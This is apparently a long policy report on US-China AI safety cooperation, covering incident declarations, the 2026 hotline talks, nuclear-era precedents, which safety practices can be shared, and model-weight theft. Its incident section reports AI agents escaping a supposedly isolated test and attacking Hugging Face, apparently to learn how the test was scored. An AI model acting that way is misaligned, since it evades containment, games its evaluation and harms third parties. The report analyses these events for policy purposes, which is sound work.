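| Evaluation methods | Tests for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and for actions by the model that nobody authorised. Company staff ran them all. A government institute repeated the cyber tests. |
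| Risk thresholds | The board stops a release if the model can break into a defended network without human help. |
| Security level | Meets the minimum for stored weights that both countries have agreed. Outside testers last checked in September. |
| Incident contact | A duty office that answers day and night, with a second office as backup. The two sides exchange a test message every month. |

The declaration page gives each site's region but not its address. India and Pakistan need exact coordinates because they have promised not to attack the nuclear sites on their lists, but a rival that only wants to know the scale of a training programme does not need them. The page also omits test scores, because the rival could use them to judge how close the race is.

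Some entries in the declaration are easier for a rival to check than others. A large site is visible in satellite images, and anyone can call the duty office to check that someone answers. For the entries on tests, thresholds and security, a rival has to take the company's word until someone can confirm them technically at a later stage.

The thresholds entry is more realistic than it may look, because developers in both countries have published such rules. Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* describes a scheme by the Chinese developer Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia that sorts models into green, yellow and red. A developer may publish the weights of a green model in full. It releases a yellow one in stages, or keeps the weights on its own servers while testers assess them, and it holds back a red one for review. An American reader of such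 a declaration would learn what leads a Chinese laboratory to hold back a model, but nothing about how the laboratory trains its models.

Fist and colleagues want American companies to publish more than this, including how far they have automated their own AI research and what has gone wrong in the process. They concede that some of this information may be suitable only for sharing with the US government. They would also require disclosure only about risk management and let companies decide what to publish about the science. A declaration to a rival should include only what the company already publishes or could publish safely, since the government cannot take back information once it is shared.

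### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Scholars discussed these matters before governments did. *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* describes five years of unofficial meetings between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing. The two teams agreed that people must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. On 15 November 2023, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed an official dialogue. In early 2024, the Brookings and Tsinghua teams compared their governments' published definitions of six groups of terms, such as "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality", without trying to merge them.

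That dialogue met once under Biden, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. White House and State Department officials met a team led by China's foreign ministry, and the two sides issued no joint statement. In separate accounts of the meeting, the US mentioned concern about China's misuse of AI, and China objected to US restrictions on its AI industry. In November 2024, at a meeting in Peru, Biden and Xi did affirm that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

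Donald Trump and Xi returned to the idea of a dialogue in Beijing in May 2026, though Lim and Kok report that they did not formalise it. On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, which Beijing denied. The talks still went ahead, and on 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, but did not explain how it would work. A day later, according to 凤凰网's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026), he told CNBC that both sides had agreed to a hotline or "incident line".

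The presidents met in Washington that week. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit closed without a formal AI agreement. Each government then published its own list of results. The White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, as The News International's *US, China agree on AI ‘communication channel’ after Trump-Xi summit* (2026) reports. It also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's term for AI, that would next meet by November. *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state agency Xinhua, reports that the two countries agreed to a dialogue on artificial intelligence and a channel for "AI-related incidents".

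At a dinner in New York on 10 November, Bessent described what he expected from the coming talks, including the exchange of testing methods. The Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, also spoke. 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026) reports that Xie called for cooperation on trade, technology and culture, and attributes the plans for AI only to Bessent.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The evidence for their unwritten agreement on military decisions is Bessent's account. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both his account and Xinhua's, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. Xi's statement also covers civilian AI and contains no rule about military operations.

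| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence", a term both leaders accepted | Artificial intelligence |
| September talks in New York | Established an AI dialogue | Discussed AI during trade consultations |
| Purpose of the dialogue | Avoid misunderstandings and exchange testing methods | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| What the channel is for | Serious incidents, or threats to national security | AI-related incidents |
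| Shenzhen | No major military action by AI alone | AI stays under human control |

The difference over the name may be harmless. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's claim that both leaders agreed on the name, and China kept using its own term. Disagreement over what the channel covers could cause trouble, because "serious", "threat to national security" and "AI-related" would each include a different set of incidents.

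China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) places the September exchange within the economic consultations. Bessent and He, who are in charge of it, run economic policy, whereas diplomats and national security staff led the Geneva meeting. Economic officials meet often, which helps, but they do not command the people who would notice a cyberattack, and a tariff dispute could interrupt their work.

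Neither government has published a definition of an incident, a deadline, a format or the name of the office that will answer. 虎嗅网's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, described the channel in late September as a concept and said the main dispute was over who decides whether a threat is serious. It predicted that China would resist any threshold that Washington set alone. The presidents did not resolve this in Shenzhen. iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* quotes Trump as supporting safety measures "at least on a minimal basis" and reports that, when a journalist asked what these would be, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions.

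聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides had confirmed 27 November for the next round of the dialogue. No public account of a meeting that day is known, and there is no sign that either government has used the channel. The next scheduled occasion is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where the presidents are expected to hold their fourth meeting of the year, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

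### Two incidents from the summer of 2026

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers around the world, many of them Chinese, share AI models. AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into it between 11 and 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that the agents were probably its own, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August 2026. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported the same month that OpenAI had been running the agents in a supposedly isolated cybersecurity test. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

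If the channel had existed in July, the US government would have had little to report through it at first. From 16 July it could have known that a large automated attack had taken place, but not who was behind it. OpenAI recognised its own agents four days later, but had no federal duty to tell the government. Fist and colleagues describe a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, that would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. If the 72 hours had started when OpenAI recognised its agents, it would have had to tell the government by 23 July, ten days after the attack ended.

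A message to Beijing would have been most useful before that, while nobody knew where the attack came from. Hundreds of coordinated agents attacking a platform that both countries use could look like a state operation, and Chinese and American officials might each have suspected the other. A two-line notice on 16 July, stating that the source was unknown and that the Americans were investigating, would have reduced that risk.

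Whether the incident met the threshold depends on which of the announced wordings applies. It was clearly "AI-related", and runaway agents were among the main risks on which the two sides sought common ground in September, according to 星島日報's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026). But an American official could reasonably have argued that one company's test had damaged another company without threatening any nation's security. A Chinese official could have replied that a model able to escape its test and organise a break-in is a threat wherever it strikes. Under the wording the United States proposed, the American official would have decided, and China would probably have read about the incident in the press.

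The second incident was access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. Australia received a report of it on 10 September, 12 weeks later. A 72-hour reporting limit that ran from the event would have expired on 21 June. The two dates do not show how much of the delay came from failing to notice the access and how much from failing to report it. Better monitoring shortens the first delay, while a legal deadline shortens only the second.

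The case shows how slowly a report can arrive even without rivalry, and a government that learns of its companies' mishaps after 12 weeks cannot warn a rival in 12 hours. A channel between Washington and Beijing would not have helped Australia, however, because it is not a party to the dialogue or the agreement. It is also not clear that access to one portal threatens national security, although a health insurance system holds personal records on most of the population.

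虎嗅网 describes a third event that would test the channel harder. In the spring, during the US-Iran conflict, American military analysts used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship, and it produced a false report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapon parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. CNN reported the story, citing four sources. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter. Because the talks began two days after CNN's report, the commentary suggests that the incident led to the channel, but neither government has made that connection.

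In this case, the only people who knew had a reason to keep quiet. To use the channel, Washington would have had to tell Beijing that it had almost boarded a Chinese ship by mistake. The false alarms of 1979 and 1983 suggest that it would have said nothing. If the troops had gone aboard, however, Washington could have used the channel to explain the mistake while the Chinese navy was deciding how to respond.

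A clearer threshold could cover most of these cases. Each side might promise to send a first notice within 24 hours of learning that an AI system, acting without its operator's permission, has entered computers in the other country or done something that the other country could mistake for a state's attack. The Hugging Face intrusion would qualify because its origin was unclear, but the Medicare access would not unless Australia joined. Covering a boarding of the ship would require a separate clause on military action based on an AI error.

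Some threshold is necessary, because there are too many incidents to report them all. 虎嗅网 cites a count by CLTR, a British organisation, of 306 cases of AI escaping its users' control in July, or about ten a day. A duty officer who received ten notices a day would soon stop reading them closely.

### Missing data, false statements and exposed weaknesses

Governments cannot share information that companies have not given them. Lee and Hedlin consider this the most urgent problem on both sides. No federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, though some states have passed laws of their own. The FRONTIER Act and a second bill on incident reporting have stalled. The accord that leading developers signed at the White House in September does not require them to notify regulators and sets no deadlines. The federal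 centre that tests models has a yearly budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart.

China's government has wide powers over its technology companies and has recently required safety tests and protections against loss of control. But it divides oversight among the internet regulator, the industry and science ministries, the planning commission and others. Some of these bodies lack technical staff, while many of the best experts work at private institutes that cannot demand access to a company's model or records. Chinese developers that publish their models' weights also cannot see what users do with them, so they may never hear of an incident.

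Lee and Hedlin propose domestic remedies. The United States would make testing compulsory, with outside auditors chosen and paid by an industry body or a government agency. In China, the internet regulator would define what companies must report, and technical bodies would check the tests. These steps are sensible, but the two governments can open the channel before completing them. A short rule requiring companies to call one office within 72 hours needs no new testing laboratory, and it would have covered OpenAI's discovery in July.

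The second objection is that a government can lie, as the Soviet Union did in its returns on biology. A false declaration might do harm if it persuaded a rival to relax or, as with Khrushchev's missile boasts, to speed up its own program. Asking for facts, such as the number of large sites, that the other side can check against other information partly answers this objection. Repeated declarations also help, because a company that describes the same threshold every year and then releases a model that plainly exceeds it has given its rival written evidence of the breach. A declaration offers no protection against a state that lies consistently about things nobody can see, and the recipient should not reduce its own precautions because of one.

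Propaganda is a more immediate danger than outright lying. After Shenzhen, Bessent claimed that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). That gives Chinese officials good reason to think that an honest notice about a Chinese model would appear on American television the next day. The two sides could agree to keep notices confidential for a set period and not to treat them as admissions of fault. Neither rule would stop a politician who wanted to break it, but a side that leaked a notice would receive no further ones.

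A warning also exposes the sender's weaknesses. Reporting the flaw an agent escaped through shows the rival's hackers where to look, and reporting a stolen model shows that the company's defences failed. The sender can avoid much of this exposure by splitting the report in two. The first message would give the time, the kind of system the agents reached, whether the activity has stopped, and whether a person ordered it. Technical details would follow only after engineers had repaired the flaw, and only if the other side needed them to protect itself. Computer emergency response teams already handle many software flaws in this order.

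The hardest weakness to manage may be the embarrassment of the official who has to send the notice. If the Chinese military's silence in 2023 came from officers who feared blame, a better definition of "incident" would not have made them pick up the telephone. The risk reduction centres avoided part of this problem because most of their messages were routine. Staff who announced launches and inspections every week did not need much courage to send one more form. Washington and Beijing could get the same benefit by sending the yearly declaration, the monthly test message and minor corrections through the office that would also send a warning. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that named contacts, a classification of incidents and emergency procedures would help to establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. He added that both sides would have to accept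 that they share vulnerabilities, but would not need to trust each other first.

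## Sharing safety and security practices

A warning reaches a rival only after something has gone wrong, and both sides would prefer to prevent the accident. The United States has tried to help other nuclear powers prevent accidents since 1962, when it wanted the Soviet Union to put better locks on its warheads. It later tried to help Russia, China and Pakistan, with very uneven results.

### Permissive action links

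A permissive action link is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon. It interrupts the electrical path to the parts that arm the weapon and restores it only after someone enters the right code. A thief, or an officer acting without orders, could have the weapon and still be unable to arm it. The first models, from the early 1960s, were electromechanical switches with short numerical codes. Later ones had longer codes, shut down after several wrong guesses, and sat so deep inside that nobody could reach them without damaging the weapon.

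In June 1962, President John F. Kennedy ordered the locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, some of which were on allied aircraft with few American guards nearby. He had good reason to want them on Soviet weapons too, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed as many Americans as an authorised one, and the United States might have retaliated before learning that the launch was unauthorised. A lock would not have helped the Soviet Union attack, since it does not make missiles faster or more accurate.

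The best-documented disclosure was a December 1962 speech by John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, at a public symposium at the University of Michigan. He described American precautions against accidental war, including the new locks. American officials hoped the Soviet Union would take similar steps.

Later accounts also describe private conversations between American and Soviet scientists, though there is less evidence of these from the time. Some retellings go further. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), from the American research organisation RAND, says that the United States "shared technology" with its key rival. The speech explained to Moscow what the lock did and, in outline, how it worked, but no known public record shows Washington handing over a lock or the engineering drawings for one. The Soviet Union later had coded locks of its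 own, but nobody has established how much their designers learned from the Americans.

### Help for Russia after 1991

The collapse of the Soviet Union left long-range nuclear weapons in four countries. In December 1991 Congress passed a law, sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, that let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million to help move, guard and destroy them. This work became the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme.

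The United States paid contractors to cut up missiles, bombers and submarines. It also bought armoured blankets to protect warheads in transit and equipment to make railway wagons more secure. Over two decades it spent more than $10 billion on this programme and related ones. By the end of 1996 Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had sent all their warheads to Russia. By 2012 the programme had, by its own count, helped to deactivate more than 7,600 warheads and destroy about 900 intercontinental missiles. The count overstates what the money achieved, because the START treaty already required Russia to destroy many of the missiles.

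The weapons scientists began a parallel effort. In February 1992 the directors of American and Russian weapons laboratories visited each other's sites, and from 1994 the laboratories worked together to protect uranium and plutonium from theft. They started with only about $2 million, installing gates, cameras and radiation detectors and setting up measured inventories that would show if material went missing. By the end of 1994 they had secured a building at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, while disputes about access were still delaying the two governments' official programme. An agreement that December extended the exchanges to the safety and security of warheads.

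Russia let the Pentagon's agreement expire in June 2013 because it no longer wanted to be an aid recipient and objected to terms that protected American contractors from lawsuits. Some joint work continued under a narrower agreement, but Russian officials ended most of it at the end of 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea and Western countries imposed sanctions. The fences, detectors and trained staff remained. A country can keep using the security practices it has learned after cooperation ends, whereas inspectors lose their right of access when the treaty granting it ends.

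### China and Pakistan

In the mid-1990s, scientists from the American weapons laboratories also began discussing nuclear material accounting, export controls and ways to verify a test ban with Chinese colleagues. In July 1998 they held a joint demonstration of material protection at a research institute near Beijing. Permissive action links were not part of this work. David Sanger and William Broad reported in The New York Times in 2007 that the Clinton administration had declined to share these locks with China because it feared revealing too much about American weapons.

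The exchange collapsed in 1999. In May, a House committee chaired by Christopher Cox published a report accusing China of stealing design information on America's most advanced nuclear warheads, partly through contacts between scientists. The Chinese embassy in Belgrade was bombed the same month. China lost interest in the exchange, and Congress restricted foreign visits to the laboratories.

The Cox Report's charges went further than the evidence. American intelligence agencies had concluded in April that espionage had probably helped China's weapons programme, but also credited open publications and China's own research, and could not say whether China had obtained complete designs. Scholars at Stanford University criticised the Cox Report for errors of fact. Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist whom the press had linked to the case, spent nine months in jail and pleaded guilty to one count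 of mishandling defence information. Prosecutors never charged him with spying for China. The public evidence did not show that China had learned any American warhead secrets through the work on material accounting, but the exchange ended.

The two governments later tried again in a less sensitive field. According to NTI, a nuclear security organisation in Washington, they opened a joint training centre outside Beijing in 2016, but strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation there. Experts from both countries still met at the centre on 28 and 29 July 2026 for unofficial talks.

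The Bush administration considered giving Pakistan permissive action links after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Sanger and Broad reported that it decided against this, citing legal restrictions, and that some officials also feared teaching Pakistan too much about American weapons. RAND reports another worry, that better control over launches would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness. Pakistani officials suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling the weapon.

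The United States instead spent almost $100 million over six years on less sensitive help, including helicopters, night-vision goggles, nuclear detection equipment and training. Pakistan would not let American officials see where much of the equipment went, so they could not tell how well it worked.

### Why some transfers succeeded

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, compares these four relationships in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). The United States had a motive to help in each, so motive alone cannot explain the different results. Ding attributes the differences to a combination of how complex the technology is and how well the two countries' scientists know each other.

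A rival's engineers can reproduce a simple device from a general description, so a speech was enough to explain the early locks. By the 1990s the locks were part of a weapon's electronics, and adapting one meant discussing the weapon itself. Nuclear material accounting also involves a great deal of tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing the work and cannot fully write down. Experts have to teach it in person, which gives both sides opportunities to learn things they should not. Scientists who have worked together before are better at judging what they can safely discuss, and their governments are more willing to let them try. American and Russian scientists built such relationships in the 1990s, but American scientists had much weaker ties with China and Pakistan.

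RAND also stresses earlier contact, and uses it to explain the Soviet case. This explanation fits the later work in Russia better than the Soviet one, because people don't need to be friends to read the text of a speech.

The cases are too few to rule out other explanations, and the same country offered the help each time. Russia, unlike China, badly needed money in the 1990s. Pakistan had built its weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which created legal problems that did not arise in the other three cases. Scientific contact also did not protect the exchange with China from political scandal. Congress turned against the exchange while it was producing the kind of relationships that Ding considers necessary.

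Ding's distinction is still useful for AI. Governments that distrust each other can exchange written descriptions now, but should expect hands-on work to take years to arrange. They would also do better not to send each other finished software, since the recipient may fear a hidden switch, as Pakistan did. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) describes a recent parallel, in which China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude and Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model.

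### RAND's case for leaving technology out

RAND wants the United States to engage Chinese experts early, so that the two sides know each other if they later need to cooperate. It would leave most technical matters out of those talks, because a method that makes AI safer can also make it more capable.

This can happen in several ways. Some methods serve either purpose directly. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, and it works whether the raters reward freedom and equality or Communist Party ideology. Other methods can be used in ways their inventors didn't intend. For example, a developer could train a model on a test designed to measure its hacking ability. Safety research can also lead to unexpected discoveries. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings to understand its behaviour, has in a few cases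 inspired more efficient model designs. Those designs are no safer, but they help developers who are short of chips, such as those in China.

RAND partly accepts the argument that skilled Chinese researchers will discover most of these methods anyway, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if progress speeds up. Its own examples differ in how much of a lead sharing them would give up. American researchers published the basic method of learning from human feedback in 2017, so Chinese developers would learn nothing new from discussing it. An unpublished interpretability result, however, could save them months of work. Negotiators should therefore ask whether the other side already has a method, as well as whether it has two uses.

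RAND considers it safer to share risk-management frameworks, "if-then commitments" (promises to take a certain precaution if a model reaches a certain ability), thresholds for dangerous behaviour, and experience of running a safety institute. The United States could also learn from China about incident reporting. When RAND wrote in January 2025, all three of China's regulations on AI systems required some form of it, while American officials were still debating how to design a scheme.

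### Six practices

The table applies Ding's question about descriptions and RAND's question about capability to six practices developers use. It also covers whether an exchange would expose the sender. The answers are judgements, and a company's engineers could reasonably change some of them after looking at the details.

| Practice | Is a description enough? | Could it reveal a weakness? | Would it make the rival's model more useful? |
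|---|---|---|---|
| Incident response | Mostly, though staff need drills | Only if it shows what the company cannot monitor | Hardly |
| Evaluation protocols | For the procedure, but not for getting the best results | Yes, if it includes thresholds or test questions | Possibly, if developers train on the tests |
| Safeguards against biological misuse | For the design of a filter | Yes, if it lists what the filter catches | Indirectly, by making release easier |
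| Insider-threat programmes | Yes | Yes, if it explains what alerts the guards | No |
| Protection of weights | For general rules, but not for specialised hardware | Yes, if it describes a particular site | No |
| Keeping agents within their authorised scope | For outside limits, but not for training | Yes, if it describes known escapes | Yes |

Incident response is the easiest practice to share. Staff who discover a runaway agent have to cut its network access, cancel its passwords, preserve the logs and find out what else it reached. A checklist for this takes a few pages. Drills are harder to put in writing, but each side can run its own and compare lessons afterwards. Xiao mentions that an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, so a defender in one country may already depend on tools from the other.

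**Evaluation protocols** are already on the official agenda, and Bessent expects the talks to also cover methods for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", as quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. A protocol can specify how many attempts a model gets, which tools it may use and who checks the score, without revealing the test questions. But getting a model's best performance takes practice and involves the techniques that Bucknall and colleagues consider risky to share.

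American secrecy rules could limit this exchange. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an executive order of June 2026 set up a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities because public thresholds could reveal sensitive information about attack and defence. Bessent's officials may therefore be unable to discuss the cyber tests that matter most to them. They could still describe the procedure around the tests, which allows developers to voluntarily submit a model to the government up to 30 days before release.

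**Safeguards against biological misuse** often include a classifier, a separate program that reads a conversation and flags or blocks dangerous requests. A nuclear example shows how developers can share one. Asia Society reports that the US National Nuclear Security Administration and its laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024. They also built a nuclear classifier with the company and are sharing the method with other developers through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. American and Chinese developers could do something similar for biology by describing how to build and test a classifier, while each country's own experts decide what it should block. They could then share the method without revealing sensitive details.

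Such a filter can also lead a company to release a model that it would otherwise hold back. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recall that Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 and in June released Claude Fable 5, a version with safeguards that block sensitive questions about cybersecurity and biology. The filter made the model safer to release, and the release gave far more people access to a powerful system. Filters also do little for open-weight models, because a user who downloads the weights can run them without the filter. MacCarthy and Schonander consider the security of such models an unsolved problem that the two countries should study together.

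**Insider-threat programmes** try to stop employees from stealing secrets or sabotaging systems. Nuclear forces screen their staff and require two people to be present for sensitive work. An AI company could likewise require two people to be present when anyone copies weights or changes a safety filter. These rules are simple to describe and do not make a model more capable. However, the rival's intelligence service may be trying to recruit an insider, and knowing which downloads or working hours trigger an alert would help it avoid detection.

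**Protection of weights** raises the same problem for data centres. Two companies can agree that they should encrypt stored weights and keep them on as few machines as possible. But more advanced protection depends on specialised hardware, and an engineer who helps to install it will learn where the data centre is vulnerable. For now, the two sides would do best to limit their cooperation to common standards, as Bucknall and colleagues suggest.

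**Keeping agents within their authorised scope** is the most difficult of the six. Developers can limit an agent from outside by giving it few passwords, closing its connection to the internet and requiring a person to approve risky steps. Engineers already know these methods from ordinary computer security, so a written guide would be enough to share them. Developers can also train the agent to respect the limits of its task. This training relies on choices about data and rewards that teams learn by trial and error, so a useful exchange would require the kind of close technical work that Ding considers hardest between rivals. The exchange would also improve the product, since customers will give more work to an agent that does only what it should, and an army would value the same quality. The two governments could share the outside limits but not the training methods.

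### Who should talk to whom

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, want technical experts from government agencies to hold regular exchanges. Each side would describe its own methods for a short list of risks and adopt whatever it found useful, without making its precautions conditional on the other's. In the 1962 speech, Washington likewise explained the lock and asked for nothing in return.

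They would keep export controls, Chinese access to American models and limits on open models off the agenda. Access is already contentious because Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request to use Mythos. Others want more from the talks. MacCarthy and Schonander cite Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who hopes for agreements that constrain AI development in China and, to a lesser extent, in the United States. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, favours agreed red lines on matters such as cyber operations and model theft. Either kind of agreement would be more valuable than an exchange of advice if it worked, but it would be much harder to conclude and would need verification.

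MacCarthy and Schonander blame the poor results of the 2024 Geneva meeting on a mismatch between the delegations, since the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign-policy officials. Asia Society instead describes both delegations as generalists who lacked the technical capacity to deal with frontier models. On either account, the remedy is to send people who understand the models together with people who can make decisions.

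Such pairs are hard to assemble because of what Asia Society calls the "expertise-authority gap". In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has more experience testing frontier models than any other part of government, but it cannot block a release, and companies cooperate with it voluntarily. In April 2026 the White House removed the center's new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. China has no equivalent agency. Its AI Safety and Development Association is a network of institutes that does no testing itself, though some members test models, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Another member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on an American trade blacklist, which would make its participation awkward. China's foreign ministry can speak for the country abroad but cannot give orders to the agencies that oversee AI.

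Asia Society expects a workable arrangement to take at least one to two years to build. It suggests a layered structure in which expert bodies compare tests under the supervision of senior officials, alongside a few narrow confidence-building measures. The misuse of AI for biological and nuclear weapons may be the best first subject, because neither government wants third parties to acquire them. Cyberattacks are a more delicate subject because each country suspects the other of carrying them out.

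Camp and Bachman (2025), of Sandia National Laboratories, whose engineers developed the first permissive action links, propose starting outside government in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*. They count at least eight unofficial or semi-official US–China dialogues on AI since 2022, only two of them specifically on frontier safety, and find that diplomats and military people outnumber engineers. They would bring in companies and scientists, with Sandia's Cooperative Monitoring Center as a neutral host. The centre helped American and Russian scientists work on arms control in the 1990s. Chinese participants may doubt the neutrality of an American nuclear weapons laboratory, though, and the Cox Report described visits by Chinese scientists to such laboratories as an espionage risk.

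Xiao, of Tsinghua University, prefers meeting online or in a third country, and favors a joint technical working group that meets regularly. She wants researchers to be able to attend without fear that doing so will later lose them a visa or harm their employer. She also asked both governments not to impose new sanctions just before a dialogue. The American accusations of distillation came five days after her article appeared.

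Brookings and Tsinghua have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks since October 2019, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). If Ding is right, such talks are valuable partly because participants will already know each other when a government wants help with something that no document can explain. The current talks will be less useful for this purpose if few of the participants build or test models.

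### Two further objections

Any security strong enough to stop a criminal gang from stealing Chinese model weights would also make it harder for American spies to copy them, and copying a secret model is one of the surest ways to find out what it can do. The nuclear comparison is weak here, because locks on Soviet warheads did not stop American satellites from counting missiles.

Whether the United States should help a rival guard its model weights depends on who else might steal them. If a terrorist group or a third government could obtain them, Americans might be safer with the weights well guarded than with a chance to examine them. The United States would also lose little intelligence on models whose weights are already public. If Chinese companies stop releasing the weights of their best models, the United States would have reason to ask for agreed tests of those models in return for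 help with security. MacCarthy and Schonander would dislike such a bargain, but the two sides can share general standards without one.

Sharing safety practices may also encourage a rival to take risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed* predicts this for some races, and American officials feared it in Pakistan's case. RAND worries that China might put somewhat safer but still unreliable AI into its weapons, where a failure could start a crisis.

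The risk of sharing a safety method depends largely on whether the rival is waiting for it before deploying AI. Chinese developers have already released capable models to the public, so a better filter for dangerous biological information on their online services would mostly reduce an existing danger. But if a military has held back from using AI agents because it cannot control them, reliable control methods could remove its main reason for caution. The same technique can therefore be worth sharing with a chatbot company but unwise to share with an army. In both China and the United States, a government that receives the technique can pass it between them.

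## Protecting weights and source code from theft and leaks

Governments can share security advice in writing, but inspection brings a rival's people and equipment into a developer's facilities. Developers have to protect their weights and code before that happens, because improving security afterward cannot retrieve files that someone has already copied.

A visitor may need only a moment alone with a computer to compromise it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Shared software can also contain a backdoor. In March 2024 an engineer found one in xz, a free compression program that runs on many of the world's servers. The person who planted it had spent about two years earning the maintainer's trust. Attackers would have reason to spend as long compromising a tool that American and Chinese companies both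 ran to check each other. They can also use a list of sites to work out which suppliers to approach. In 2013 hackers got into the American retailer Target through a heating and cooling contractor.

RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights. One is to use access that the organisation that holds them has approved, and an inspector would have such access.

### Weights, code and trade secrets

The best-known leaks of model weights began with people who had permission to use them. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the weights on 4chan. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of its models. RAND counts one of these cases, "and arguably two", as a permanent leak of one of the most capable models of its time. An inspector who took away a copy of the weights could leak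 them too, as the researchers Meta approved could.

There is much less public evidence of intruders stealing weights. Alper reports in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that few such cases have come to light. She also reports that Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI on 30 September 2026. Khanna asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access their weights, and for details of their defences. The companies did not immediately comment.

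The short public record of thefts is weak evidence that the weights are safe. Owners may not notice that someone has copied a file, and many national security experts told RAND that most attacks they knew of by the best-equipped states never became public. Khanna's letters could produce better evidence, but companies may answer him in confidence or not at all.

Thefts of source code are better documented. In March 2022 Microsoft confirmed that a group called Lapsus$ had stolen some of its code through a single compromised account. The group had posted what it said was code for Bing and Cortana. Microsoft said its security did not depend on keeping code secret, which is a reasonable answer for a search engine but not for a frontier model's training code. In September 2026 Google's threat researchers reported that hackers were now targeting AI models and source code, according to CNN's *US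 claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*.

Employees can take trade secrets without breaking in. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes how prosecutors charged a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, in 2024 with taking AI secrets while working with two Chinese companies. According to the indictment, he pasted text from Google's files into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs, and uploaded them to a personal account. He took more than 500 files this way. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at the office door to make it look like he was at work. A jury convicted him in January 2026. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that runs them, so encrypting the company's model weights would not have protected the files.

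### The distillation accusations

Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, requires no access to the developer's building or files. Companies often distill their own models to produce cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of doing so on an industrial scale. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* sets out the charges:

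| Company | What the agencies allege |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok since late 2024 |
| Moonshot AI | Millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT from mid-2025, for its Kimi models |
| Alibaba | Distillation of Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025, for its Qwen models |
| MiniMax | Extraction of reasoning and training data, and attempts to manipulate the coding tool Claude Code |
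| StepFun | Extraction of reasoning and coding abilities in late 2025 and early 2026 |
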